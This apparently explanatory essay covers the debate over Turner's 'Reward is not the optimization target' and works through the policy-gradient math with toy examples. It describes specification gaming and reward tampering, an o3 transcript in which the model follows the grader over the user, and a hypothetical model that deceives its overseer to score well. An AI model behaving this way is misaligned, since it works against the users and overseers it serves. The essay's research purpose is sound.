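# Does policy-gradient training make reward an AI's goal, or only strengthen the computations that earned it?

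## What the argument claims and what it opposes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring process assigns the action a number called the reward, and a training procedure changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In everyday English a reward is something one wants, but AI safety researchers disagree about whether this training produces systems that want reward. A capable system that cared about its score above everything else might abandon its task whenever doing so would score higher, or try to take over the scoring process. In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people expected this outcome for a bad reason. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and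 that those computations need not be about reward.

### A robot and a bin

In a version of an example Turner uses, a robot learns to put rubbish in a bin. A neural network, called the policy, takes in the robot's camera image and outputs probabilities for its possible next actions, such as rolling forward, turning or closing the gripper. The network's parameters, often millions of numbers, determine how it turns an image into probabilities. The robot draws one action from those probabilities and carries it out. When a piece of rubbish lands in the bin, a supervisor presses a button that sends a reward of 1 to the training procedure. Otherwise the reward is 0. The training procedure then makes an update, a small change to the parameters that raises the probability of the actions that came before the 1. After many thousands of rounds, the robot tidies reliably.

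The rubbish may have reached the bin after two hundred actions, most of them irrelevant to getting it there. Credit assignment is how an update spreads over those actions and the parameters that produced them. Some of the parameters will belong to circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out an identifiable computation and affect which action the network outputs. One circuit might detect rubbish near the centre of the image, and another might drive the gripper towards it.

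Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the agent receives a representation of the environment's state at each time step and chooses an action, then one step later receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The word "agent" here covers two things that the dispute requires us to distinguish: the training procedure, which receives the reward, and the policy, which chooses the actions and need not receive the reward as an input. Vladimir Mikulik made this distinction in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), noting that in the standard arrangement the policy picks each action independently of the reward signal, and the training procedure uses the reward only between actions, to improve the policy.

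A language model fits the same description. Its policy turns the text so far into probabilities over the next token (a word or a piece of one), and each token is an action. The reward comes from a grader, which may be a set of unit tests, a human rater or a second network that predicts human ratings. Unlike the robot, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text before it receives any reward, in a stage called pretraining.

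### The view under attack

Turner opens his essay with a quotation from the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes its subject as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This could describe the training procedure, which searches for parameters that earn a lot of reward, and nobody in the debate denies that. It could also describe the trained robot, which would then be putting rubbish in the bin in order to get the reward of 1. People who hold the view Turner attacks move from the first reading to the second without an argument, as though wanting reward were part of what it means to have learned from reward.

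Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of some number the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify what a goal must be like for this to hold. Even where it holds, the hypothesis only concerns whether a goal can be written as a reward. It doesn't establish that a system trained on that reward adopts the goal, though it makes that step look safer than it is.

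Turner and his readers disagree about how many people ever made the mistake. Turner says he made it himself, after a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory. In a follow-up on his own site, where he writes as TurnTrout, he adds Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose widely read "List of Lethalities" he interprets as predicting disaster partly on this basis, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. These are Turner's accounts of other people's views, and he reports that Bengio seemed to back away from the strong version when questioned after a talk. Several readers of the 2022 essay thought he was exaggerating. Daniel Filan defended the textbook sentences as correct on their plainest reading. Another commenter proposed distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's target, and predicted that most researchers would answer sensibly if asked in those terms. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher,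 held that most serious people in his field already understood the distinction, but Turner replied that he was still explaining it every week.

So some of what Turner opposes may be only loose wording. But the wording does harm when someone infers that a system will grab its reward button just because it learned by reward, since that inference skips a step.

### What would count as wanting reward

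The disputed outcome is a reward optimizer, which Turner defines as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. In his pizza example, such an agent would rather receive the reward without eating than eat without receiving it.

Suppose researchers rearrange the robot's room after training. On the left is a lever that sends a reward of 1 while the rubbish stays on the floor. On the right are the rubbish and the bin, but the supervisor's button no longer works, so tidying earns nothing. A reward optimizer would consistently go left, across many kinds of rooms, while a robot whose training gave it some goal related to tidiness would go right. Nobody can distinguish the two robots by watching them tidy during ordinary training, because every piece of rubbish they put in the bin earns a 1.

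The definition concerns only an agent's choices. Turner says an agent can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get reward.

### Three claims

Turner's 2022 essay lists two claims. His follow-up lists three, because he decided that a point about definitions he had made throughout the essay should be listed separately. The three claims need different kinds of support.

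The definitional claim is that reward does not become a system's goal merely because of what "reward" and "reinforcement learning" mean. Defending this requires no experiment, only one clear case of a process that selects for one thing and produces a creature that pursues another. Turner, like Mikulik before him, gives the example of natural selection, which favoured whatever spread genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

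Turner makes a further claim about the reward function, the rule that assigns the numbers, here 1 for rubbish in the bin and 0 otherwise. He thinks that in realistic settings it usually should not be read as what decision theorists call a utility function, a statement of which outcomes are good and how good they are, although he thinks most practitioners read it that way. The 1 is used in training to change the network, and it can do that well without measuring the worth of anything. He cites reward shaping, the practice of rewarding steps on the way to a goal, as the most prominent case that does not fit the usual reading. A designer might give the robot 0.1 for approaching a crisp packet because she wants it to learn faster, even though she places no value on robots standing near crisp packets.

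The remaining claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". Turner does expect generally intelligent systems to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, as he thinks many people do. He grants in the essay that he cannot rule out systems with a strong interest in it, but he denies that this is the outcome to expect by default. He has since raised his estimate of its likelihood, partly because language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, but he still predicts that a strong interest will not arise spontaneously.

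The definitional claim and the claim about reward functions can both be true even if the prediction is false. Suppose a robot does go for the lever after ordinary training. That would be a discovery about how its training went, not something that follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, and the reward of 1 would still have acted by changing parameters. Turner draws the same conclusion in the follow-up, and for the definitional claim it seems plainly right. The claim about reward functions is a little more vulnerable to such evidence than he allows. A few such robots wouldn't undermine it, but if run after run produced a reward optimizer, the reward function would in practice be a fair description of what trained systems pursue. Turner's point about its proper role would then interest designers more than forecasters.

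### Gaming, tampering and seeking

The phrase "reward hacking" has confused much of the later argument because people use it for more than one kind of behaviour. Turner traces the confusion to a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues that covered both finding an unintended solution and pursuing the reward number for its own sake.

Specification gaming is earning high reward by an unintended solution. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm earned it by flipping the block over. Reward tampering is changing the mechanism that computes or stores the reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a very advanced system that hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high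 value.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use "reward-seeking" for the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. In one transcript, which they describe as cherry-picked, a user asks for an odd number, but a block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning and without safety training, follows the grader instead of the user. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

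Specification gaming and reward seeking can each occur without the other. Suppose a camera scores a cleaning robot on whether the floor looks clear. If the robot sweeps rubbish under a rug, it is gaming its specification, but it may have no concept of reward. If it puts the rubbish in the bin because it expects a reward of 1, it is seeking reward without gaming the specification. Even a system that tampers with its reward may not be seeking reward. Quintin Pope, quoted by Turner, notes that a system might well want control of its reward button so that nobody could use it to change the system's values, which Pope classes as power-seeking.

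Reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues define it, is in most respects a broader notion than Turner's reward optimizer. A model that studies its grader only as a means to some other end, and would ignore the grader once it lost its leverage, is reward-seeking but not a reward optimizer. However, Turner's definition allows for an agent with no representation of reward, which the other definition excludes. An experiment that finds one has therefore not necessarily found the other.

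### How the essay came about

Turner published the essay on 25 July 2022. He credits the insight to many conversations with Pope, who had challenged his assumptions about alignment. He says he is unsure which of them came up with the idea.

The definitional claim was not new in 2022. Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward*, which grew out of a talk about his work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, distinguishes a system that some process has optimised for a goal from a system that is itself optimising for that goal. A bottle cap is only the first kind. Van Merwijk told Turner that the new essay's basic point was already in the group's paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Turner objected that the paper still called reward an "objective", which he thought misdescribed what reward does. When he reread Mikulik's essay, though, he was pleasantly surprised by how much of the point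 it contained. Another commenter pointed to a 2019 report in which K. Eric Drexler wrote that rewards serve as signals that guide training and are not sources of value to the agents. Turner says he added the claim about reward functions and a broader prediction that trained agents would probably not strongly pursue any reward signal, whether the original one or another.

Turner has since revised the essay. In a note of 15 November 2022, he withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In the version on his site, under the name TurnTrout, he explains that reward's role is not limited to strengthening existing computations. He also softens a conclusion there, replacing the statement that reward is "not an optimization target at all" with the statement that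 it does not automatically describe the trained system's values.

A note dated 18 September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction they estimate will raise expected reward. The simplest is REINFORCE, which scales each change by the reward received, and a widely used one is PPO (proximal policy optimization). A model-free method does not plan with a separate model of how the environment will respond. The restriction matters because some systems are designed to pursue reward. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks whichever actions it calculates will bring the most reward, is a reward maximizer. He suspects that the difference depends on how much of a system's computation consists of search when it chooses an action, and he expects conclusions similar to the essay's to hold for many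 model-based systems.

One contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the thesis fails even within the narrower scope because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that itself runs a learning algorithm. This objection applies to the prediction rather than the definitional claim, since it concerns what a network might come to compute after enough updates.

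## What a policy-gradient update does with the reward

Policy-gradient methods share a short formula that shows where the reward enters the update. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presents it under the name REINFORCE, for networks that sample their outputs from probabilities they compute.

### From expected reward to a parameter step

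Consider a single decision. The policy faces a situation s and can take one of several actions. It gives action a the probability π(a|s), which depends on the network's parameters, written together as θ, and taking action a earns the reward R(a). The expected reward J is the average the policy would earn if it faced s again and again:

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a|s) R(a)

The training procedure needs the direction in which to change θ so that J rises fastest. That direction is the gradient of J, written ∇J. It has one entry for each parameter, recording how quickly J would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Only the probabilities in the formula depend on θ. The rewards do not, because once the policy has picked an action its parameters have no further influence on what that action earns, a step Williams spells out in his proof. So

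∇J = Σₐ R(a) ∇π(a|s)

This is correct but hard to use, because the sum runs over every possible action and training provides the reward only for the action the policy took. A language model may have tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step.

A fact from elementary calculus gets round the problem. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity, so ∇log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇log π. Putting this into the sum gives

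∇J = Σₐ π(a|s) · R(a) ∇log π(a|s)

Each term now carries the probability that the policy takes that action, which makes the whole sum an average over the policy's own behaviour. An average is something one can estimate by sampling. The policy draws an action, the grader returns a reward R, and the training procedure computes R ∇log π(a|s). A single estimate may be a long way from ∇J, but over many draws the estimates average out to it exactly. REINFORCE then moves the parameters by a small multiple α, called the learning rate:

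θ ← θ + α R ∇log π(a|s)

The last factor, the log-probability gradient, points in the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of the action just taken. Williams proved that when all parameters share one learning rate α, the average update is α times the gradient of expected reward.

For an episode with many actions, the procedure adds up the log-probability gradients of all the actions and multiplies the sum by the episode's reward. If the robot gets a crisp packet into the bin after two hundred actions, every action gets the same multiplier of 1, including the ones where it turned in a circle. Williams found this version especially slow, and was not surprised, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before. Training comes to favor the useful actions only because, over many episodes, they occur in rewarded episodes more often than the circling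 does.

### Where the reward enters

R appears once in the update, as a number that multiplies a direction. Backpropagation computes that direction using only the network and the action it took. The procedure never differentiates the reward, so the source of the reward can be a black box, such as the supervisor's button, a set of unit tests, or a human rater's mood.

REINFORCE gets one number per attempt, whereas a procedure that could differentiate the grader would learn from a single attempt which small changes to the output would have scored higher. The update is the same whether the supervisor presses the button because the floor looks tidy or leans on it by accident, since the reward is 1 in both cases. Information about what earns reward reaches the parameters only over many attempts, through the correlation between variations in the network's behaviour and variations in the reward.

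As Mikulik noted, the policy doesn't normally receive the reward as an input either. In Williams's equations, a unit's output depends on its inputs and weights, and the reward appears only in the rule for changing those weights. His wording could suggest otherwise, because he has the reward broadcast to every unit of the network and calls each unit a learning agent.

Designers can let the policy see its score. A video game may display the score on screen, and a coding model that runs the tests before submitting its answer sees something very close to its eventual reward. The policy can use this information, like any other information from the environment, to choose its next action. The training update would still work if the score were hidden from the policy.

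### A policy with three actions

A simple example is a policy that chooses among three actions using three adjustable numbers, called logits, instead of a neural network. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of all three. When the logits are equal, each action has a probability of 33.3%.

For such a policy, the gradient of the log-probability is a vector with 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others, minus the vector of current probabilities. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) uses this form in its analysis. If the policy draws action 1, the gradient is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). With a learning rate of 0.3 and a reward of 1, the logits change by (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), and the probability of action 1 rises to 40.3%. Other rewards for the same draw give the following results.

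| Reward for action 1 | Change in the three logits | New probability of action 1 | New probability of each other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | 40.3% | 29.9% |
| 10 | +2, −1, −1 | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| 0 | none | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| −1 | −0.2, +0.1, +0.1 | 27.0% | 36.5% |

A reward of 10 moves the logits in the same direction as a reward of 1, but ten times as far. A negative reward reverses the step. A reward of 0 leaves the logits unchanged, so under plain REINFORCE the robot learns nothing directly from the episodes in which it fails. The updated logits don't record whether the reward was 10 or 1, since several rewards of 1 could have produced much the same logits.

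Actions 2 and 3 lose probability in the first two rows although the policy never sampled them. After the reward of 10, each has less than a 5% chance of being sampled, even if one of them would have given a reward of 100.

A larger reward does not always produce a larger update because, as Osband points out, deep learning optimizers often normalize gradients or limit the step size. Multiplying every reward by ten might therefore make little difference, but an action that earned ten times as much as the others in the same batch would still dominate the direction of the combined update.

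### Baselines, PPO and GRPO

Williams's formula already allowed for subtracting a number b, the baseline, from the reward, which makes the multiplier R − b. The average step stays the same as long as b does not depend on which action the policy sampled. Subtracting b changes the multiplier by the same amount for every action, and the effects of that change average to zero because the actions' probabilities always sum to one.

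A baseline can change individual updates a great deal. Suppose action 1 gets a reward of 1, action 2 gets 3 and action 3 gets 0. If the three actions are equally likely, the average reward is 1.33. Without a baseline, drawing action 1 raises its probability to 40.3%, as before. With a baseline of 1.33, the multiplier is 1 − 1.33 = −0.33, and the same draw lowers the probability of action 1 to 31.1%, so a positive reward has made the action that earned it less likely. This is one reason Turner was right to withdraw his general claim that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it.

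PPO and GRPO, which *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) counts among the most popular methods for training language models, also multiply a log-probability gradient by a number. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), that number is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. A learned value function supplies the expectation. PPO takes several steps on each batch of data and uses clipping to keep the policy from moving too far. Once an action with a positive advantage has become, say, 20% more probable than it was when the policy drew it, clipping removes any further gain from raising its probability. In the three-action example, that point comes at 40%. The first step on each batch is still the ordinary policy-gradient step, because the probabilities have not moved yet. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath*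 (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping but drops the value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the basic version, the result is the multiplier for every token of that answer. GRPO also adds a penalty, independent of the reward, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

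Limiting the size of each step strongly affects whether training works. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of their method on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with clipping at 20% averaged 0.82. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random.

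GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the link between the size of a reward and the size of its effect. Suppose the model answers each question 64 times, and a checker gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a hard question where 4 answers are right, each right answer gets a multiplier of about 3.9. On an easy question where 60 are right, each right answer gets about 0.26. The same reward of 1 therefore has fifteen times the effect on the hard question. If the checker gave 10 for a right answer instead of 1, neither multiplier would change. If all 64 answers were right, the reward would have no effect.

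### Two true descriptions of the same step

In Turner's preferred description, the policy samples an action, the action receives a numerical reward, and the update makes that behaviour more or less likely in that kind of situation. Training can only indirectly affect behaviour the policy never produces, by moving probability to or from the behaviour it does produce.

The textbook description starts with the average update, which changes the network's parameters in a direction that increases expected reward. The derivation above proves this for any network whose probabilities change smoothly with its parameters.

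The two descriptions can seem to conflict in the three-action example, because action 1's logit rises every time the policy draws action 1 but falls slightly on average. With rewards of 1, 3 and 0 and no baseline, the expected reward starts at 1.33. If the policy draws action 1, the update makes that action more likely and the better action 2 less likely, which lowers the expected reward to about 1.30. Drawing action 2 moves the logits three times as far, in favour of action 2, and drawing action 3 changes nothing. The three possible updates change the logits by an average of (−0.03, +0.17, −0.13), and applying that average would raise the expected reward to about 1.49.

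The average update also does not fully predict where a particular run ends up. Williams discusses a very simple two-action learner that always settles on one action. Its average movement is always towards the better action, but it has some chance of settling on the worse one. He compares it to a random walk between two barriers that absorb the walker. Even if the walker drifts steadily to the right on average, a run of bad luck can take it to the left barrier. He conjectures that more elaborate REINFORCE algorithms behave similarly, and that their chance of such failures is usually small and depends on the baseline. In the simplest cases, a well-chosen baseline can remove the problem.

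The textbook description is more useful for most practical purposes, since an engineer can conclude from it that the method will tend to work. Turner's description is more useful for asking what a particular training run did to a particular network, because the run changes the network through sampled steps, never through the average step.

### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

The phrase "optimization target" can refer to two things. The training algorithm's target is expected reward, the quantity its updates tend to increase. Williams describes the learning system's objective as searching the space of possible weights for a point where expected reward is highest. The policy's target, if it has one, is whatever outcome its choices steer towards across different situations, including ones that training did not cover.

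The derivation shows that the algorithm optimizes expected reward, but it doesn't show what the trained policy aims at, if anything. The three-logit policy is the clearest example. Training raises its expected reward, in line with the theorem, and produces three numbers that make one action likely. The policy doesn't represent outcomes, compare alternatives or respond to changes in circumstances. If action 2 stopped earning reward, the trained policy would still choose it. Calling it a reward maximizer because it earns a lot of reward would describe its past performance but wouldn't help predict what it would do next.

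Suppose two robots with large networks tidy equally well in training. One network finds the rubbish and steers the gripper towards it, while the other works out which movements will get the supervisor to press the button. The same update formula applies to both. It will change different parameters in each, because the log-probability gradient depends on the computations that produced the action, but nothing in the derivation favours either kind of network.

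Neither the textbook description nor Turner's settles whether a trained policy has reward as its goal. The textbook description also fits the three-logit policy, which has no goal. Turner's description leaves open that a policy pursues reward, because an update that makes rewarded behaviour more likely does so even when a computation about reward produced the behaviour.

*DeepSeekMath* expresses the updates of several training methods as a coefficient times the log-probability gradient. One of these methods is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples that people have selected, and its coefficient is always 1. This comparison is useful to Turner's side, since it would be strange to conclude that a model trained this way has the 1 as its goal. The comparison is limited, though, because a model's behaviour determines its coefficient under reinforcement learning but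 not under imitation. Reinforcement learning therefore at least gives the model something it could pursue.

### Do models "get" reward?

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates part of Turner's argument for people who picture a model as collecting reward and trying to collect more, as Ringer himself once did. He asks the reader to imagine training from the model's point of view, pretending that the model is conscious. It wakes with no memories, takes some actions and falls unconscious. While it is unconscious, an update based on the reward alters it slightly, so when it wakes, again with no memories, it is more inclined to some actions than before.

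Ringer describes reinforcement learning as selection rather than incentives, and replaces the usual analogy of a dog that learns to sit for biscuits with one about breeding. A breeder tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills those that don't. Eventually the breeder has dogs that sit on command, even though none of them has ever been given a biscuit.

Breeding is a good correction to the biscuit story but an imperfect analogy for a policy gradient. A breeder chooses among dogs that already differ and doesn't need to know why some of them sit. A policy-gradient method usually adjusts one network, and it calculates for every parameter how a small change would have affected the probability of the action taken. This is closer to operating repeatedly on a single dog, guided by a detailed map of how its brain produced the last attempt at sitting.

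Ringer also goes further than the update rule allows when he says it should be obvious that any goal a model learns will be something other than getting more reward, since the model doesn't even see the reward. An agent can have a goal about something it never observes, as when an author wants people to read her novels after her death. To pursue reward, a model needs some internal representation of reward and a disposition to act on it, and it might build the representation from other inputs. PPO can even make a prediction of reward available to the policy. Its value function learns to predict future rewards, and Schulman and colleagues allow it to share parameters with the policy, although they kept the two separate in their comparison on the robot tasks.

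Elsewhere in the post Ringer is more careful. He describes a hypothetical model that chooses its actions by pursuing an internal goal closely correlated with the reward a human overseer would assign. He says training would favour such a model, and that it might deceive the overseer to score well by its own internal measure. He also still thinks deception can arise more simply, without a goal. If people approve of misleading answers because they don't know better, training makes those answers more common. He used to be certain that a model that understands its situation would play along with training to score well. He now thinks this could happen, but only after training has somehow made the model goal-directed.

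## Which computations inside the network the update strengthens

A single reward changes some of a network's parameters a lot and others hardly at all, because the log-probability gradient has a separate entry for each parameter. Turner's original claim was simplified into the slogan that reward strengthens whatever circuits produced the action. For a small enough policy, one can work out by hand how far this is true.

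### One layer of weights

Suppose the robot chooses between only two actions, reaching forward and staying still. Two features of its situation bear on the choice. The first, x₁, is 1 when there is rubbish within reach and 0 when there isn't. The second, x₂, is 1 when another part of the network predicts that reaching will bring a reward, and 0 otherwise. The policy multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight and adds the results to get a single logit:

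z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The probability of reaching is π = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is 50% when z is 0 and approaches 100% as z grows.

When the robot reaches, REINFORCE needs the gradient of log π. A small rise in the logit raises log π by 1 − π times as much, and a small rise in weight i raises the logit by xᵢ times as much. Multiplying the two gives the change in each weight, for a learning rate α and a reward R:

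Δwᵢ = αR(1 − π)xᵢ

If the robot stays still and earns a reward, −π replaces 1 − π, and the weights of the active features fall.

The factors α, R and 1 − π are the same for both weights. Only xᵢ differs, and it records how active the feature was, not what the feature detects. With α = 0.3 and a reward of 1, the formula gives these changes:

| Situation when the robot reaches | π | Change in w₁ (rubbish) | Change in w₂ (predicted reward) |
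|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish in reach, no reward predicted | 50% | +0.15 | 0 |
| Both features fully active | 50% | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Rubbish in reach, reward prediction faint (x₂ = 0.1) | 50% | +0.15 | +0.015 |
| Both features fully active, reaching almost certain | 99% | +0.003 | +0.003 |

The first row supports Turner. If the robot isn't predicting reward when it picks up rubbish, no reward, however large, gives that prediction more influence over what the robot does. The second row supports his critics equally, because a prediction of reward that is active at that moment gains exactly as much influence as the rubbish detector. If a feature is only a tenth as active, its weight changes by a tenth as much, and its influence on the logit, which is its weight times its activity, grows by only a hundredth as much.

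Suppose both features are active in every training episode and both weights climb from 0 to 2. The robot now reaches 98% of the time when both features are active and 88% of the time when only one is. Only x₁ is active if the robot meets rubbish when it knows the supervisor's button is broken, and only x₂ is active if reaching would bring a reward but there is no rubbish. Training has given this robot two equally strong dispositions, so neither "it wants reward" nor "it wants the floor clean" describes it well.

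The average update doesn't separate the two features either. For a single on-off unit like this one, *Report on Learning Rules for Discrete-valued Networks* (2023) shows that the logit should rise exactly when acting earns more on average than not acting. The best logit is then infinitely large, so training keeps increasing the weights in ever smaller steps. How much of that increase each weight gets depends on how often and how strongly its feature is active when rewards arrive. This matters for a prediction of reward that many different tasks could share.

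### Two layers

In the one-layer policy, the update increases a large feature weight no more than a small one. Deep networks behave differently, because a feature affects the action through several weights in a row. Williams showed that REINFORCE combines naturally with backpropagation, which computes the gradient for weights in earlier layers.

Let each feature now activate a hidden unit with strength a, and let that unit push on the logit with strength b. (Real networks also apply a nonlinear function at the hidden unit, which this example omits.) The logit becomes

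z = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

The product ab is the strength of the whole path from feature to action. Raising a changes the logit in proportion to b, and raising b changes it in proportion to a. Writing g for the shared factor αR(1 − π), the updates when a feature is fully active are

Δa = gb and Δb = ga

For small steps, the strength of the path therefore grows by about g(a² + b²). This is 2g when a and b are both 1 and 0.02g when both are 0.1, so the path with the larger values grows 100 times faster.

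Suppose the rubbish path has a = b = 1 and the reward path has a = b = 0.1, so their strengths are 1 and 0.01. With both features active, the robot reaches 73% of the time. One reward raises the rubbish path to 1.167 and the reward path to 0.0117. Both grow by 17%, so the ratio between them stays the same, but the rubbish path causes almost all of the change in the robot's behaviour.

This difference accumulates. If training continues with both features active until the robot's probability of reaching is 99%, the logit is about 4.6, of which the rubbish path supplies 4.55 and the reward path 0.045. If the robot then predicts reward but sees no rubbish, its probability of reaching is only 51%. A one-layer policy that began with weights of 1 and 0.01 would have added the same amount to each and finished with 2.79 and 1.80. The prediction of reward alone would then give it an 86% probability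 of reaching.

This is the best mathematical reason to think that training favours the computations a network already has. It supports Turner's prediction only if the path that is strong at the start is related to the task. By the same algebra, training would favour acting on predictions of reward just as heavily if the network began with a strong disposition to do so. Turner's assumption about the starting point is reasonable for a network that starts from random numbers, since it would first have to learn to predict reward. But the assumption needs separate evidence for a language model, which already knows about reward from pretraining.

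### Where the slogan fails

The last row of the table is the simplest counterexample. When the robot is already 99% certain to reach, the factor 1 − π is 0.01, and a reward changes the weights by a fiftieth of what it would at even odds. The circuits that made reaching so certain produced the rewarded action, but the update barely strengthens them. When the policy samples an action that had a 1% chance, the factor is 0.99.

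Language models produce many tokens with near certainty, such as the second half of a common word, so one would expect reinforcement learning to mainly affect the other tokens. *It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning* cites Wang and colleagues, who found that the improvements concentrate at "forking tokens", where the model is uncertain which path its reasoning should take, and that updating on those tokens alone matches ordinary training.

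The update can also strengthen computations that did not help earn the reward, contrary to the slogan. Suppose x₂, the prediction of reward, is active in the one-layer policy but its weight w₂ is 0. The prediction then has no effect on the robot's choice, yet its weight rises by as much as the rubbish detector's. If w₂ were −1, the prediction would have made the action less likely, and the reward would still raise its weight. The update in this policy therefore strengthens any active input for which a larger weight would have made the action more likely. Those inputs are often also what caused the action, which is why the slogan is often roughly right.

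Something similar happens with two layers. Suppose a is 0 and b is 1, so the hidden unit influences the action but doesn't yet respond to the feature. The path has zero strength, but its update is still Δa = g, so after one reward the unit begins to respond to the feature. If a and b are both exactly 0, neither receives an update and the path stays at zero strength, but this almost never happens because designers start networks from small random values.

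A path's strength also doesn't determine how fast it grows. A path with a = 2 and b = 0.005 has a strength of 0.01, the same as the weak path above, but it grows at a rate of about 4g, twice as fast as the strong path. This case is the worrying one for language models, because pretraining may give a model a rich representation of graders and scores (a large a) that has little effect on its actions (a small b). The toy policy is far too simple to establish that real models are like this. It does show that if a model already represents reward well, we should be less reassured that it doesn't yet act on reward.

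### How GPT-3 came to use word meanings

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pressed Turner on the same weakness in the comments on the 2022 essay. He took Turner to be arguing that an agent that doesn't already think about reward will never learn to, because gradient descent, which improves a network by small steps along a gradient, is greedy and local. Christiano asked why Turner wasn't then surprised that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, ever thinks about what words mean. He wanted to know how gradient descent found that behaviour when the model wasn't yet doing it and could have kept relying on statistical associations between words.

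Turner conceded that the essay alone might leave a reader wondering why training ever works, since a network starts with random parameters. He pointed to a footnote where he had already said that training produces image classifiers from random parameters, though through local refinements that depend on the existing weights. He also noted that training for text prediction, unlike reinforcement learning, has exact gradients towards the desired output.

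His fuller answer was about an agent that learns to leave a maze. Over a batch of episodes, the update favours computations that output "right" when the exit is on the right and don't output it when a wall is there. These computations have to distinguish exits from walls, so he expects the network to develop features that represent the layout of the maze.

A small calculation supports his claim. Suppose a policy steps right half the time, and a batch contains two such steps, one into the exit for a reward of 1 and one into a wall for a reward of 0. With the same learning rate and a baseline of 0.5, a feature that is active in both places gains 0.075 from the first step and loses 0.075 from the second. A feature that is active only beside the exit gains 0.075, even if the network wasn't using it before.

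Turner held that the same argument does not extend to features that compute the value of the register where the computer stores the reward. This seems right for a feature that reads the register, because the computer stores the number only after the step. A feature that *predicts* reward is a harder case, because it would also be active beside the exit and inactive beside the wall, and would gain the same 0.075. But the network must be able to tell exits from walls before it can predict reward, and once it can do that, also representing reward brings no further benefit in this maze. Christiano replied that the task and the reward rarely coincide so exactly outside such clean examples.

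The GPT-3 question helped prompt Turner's November 2022 correction. He told Christiano that his focus on reinforcing earlier computations had been imprecise or wrong "for reasons like this", though often roughly accurate. The mathematics above supports both points. Strong existing paths usually grow fastest, but rewards also strengthen computations that played no part in earning them and create new paths.

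Turner still thinks a network is easier to change along the lines of concepts it already has. His example is someone who runs from wolves and, after being frightened by a bear, can readily learn to run from large furry animals in general. For the mathematics, he appeals to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. It is calculated for each pair of inputs by taking the gradient of the output on each, multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results.

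In the two-layer policy, the kernel for a pair of situations in which only one feature is active is a² + b², which also governed how fast the path grew. It is 2 for the rubbish path and 0.02 for the reward path. The kernel rises as training strengthens a path, so what the robot learns in one room with rubbish increasingly carries over to other such rooms. Turner makes the corresponding claim about real networks more cautiously, writing that the kernel "seems to adapt to the task at hand". He is describing how quickly a network can learn different behaviours, and a familiar concept of reward would have the same advantage as a familiar concept of rubbish.

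Researchers disagree about how much new computation reinforcement learning builds in language models. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, describe two lines of research that seem to contradict each other. One studies how training encourages longer chains of written reasoning and how these improve the model's results. The other holds that training only sharpens reasoning the model could already do, citing evidence that training works even with noisy or incorrect rewards. *It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning* cites controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggesting that genuine gains occur on problems that are difficult for the model but not out of reach. This is unsurprising given the update rule, because with a simple right-or-wrong reward, the update has no successes to reinforce on problems the model never solves and little to change on problems it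 almost always solves.

If policy-gradient training mostly sharpens tendencies the model already has, whether the trained model acts on predictions of reward will depend heavily on whether it was already inclined to do so at the end of pretraining.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

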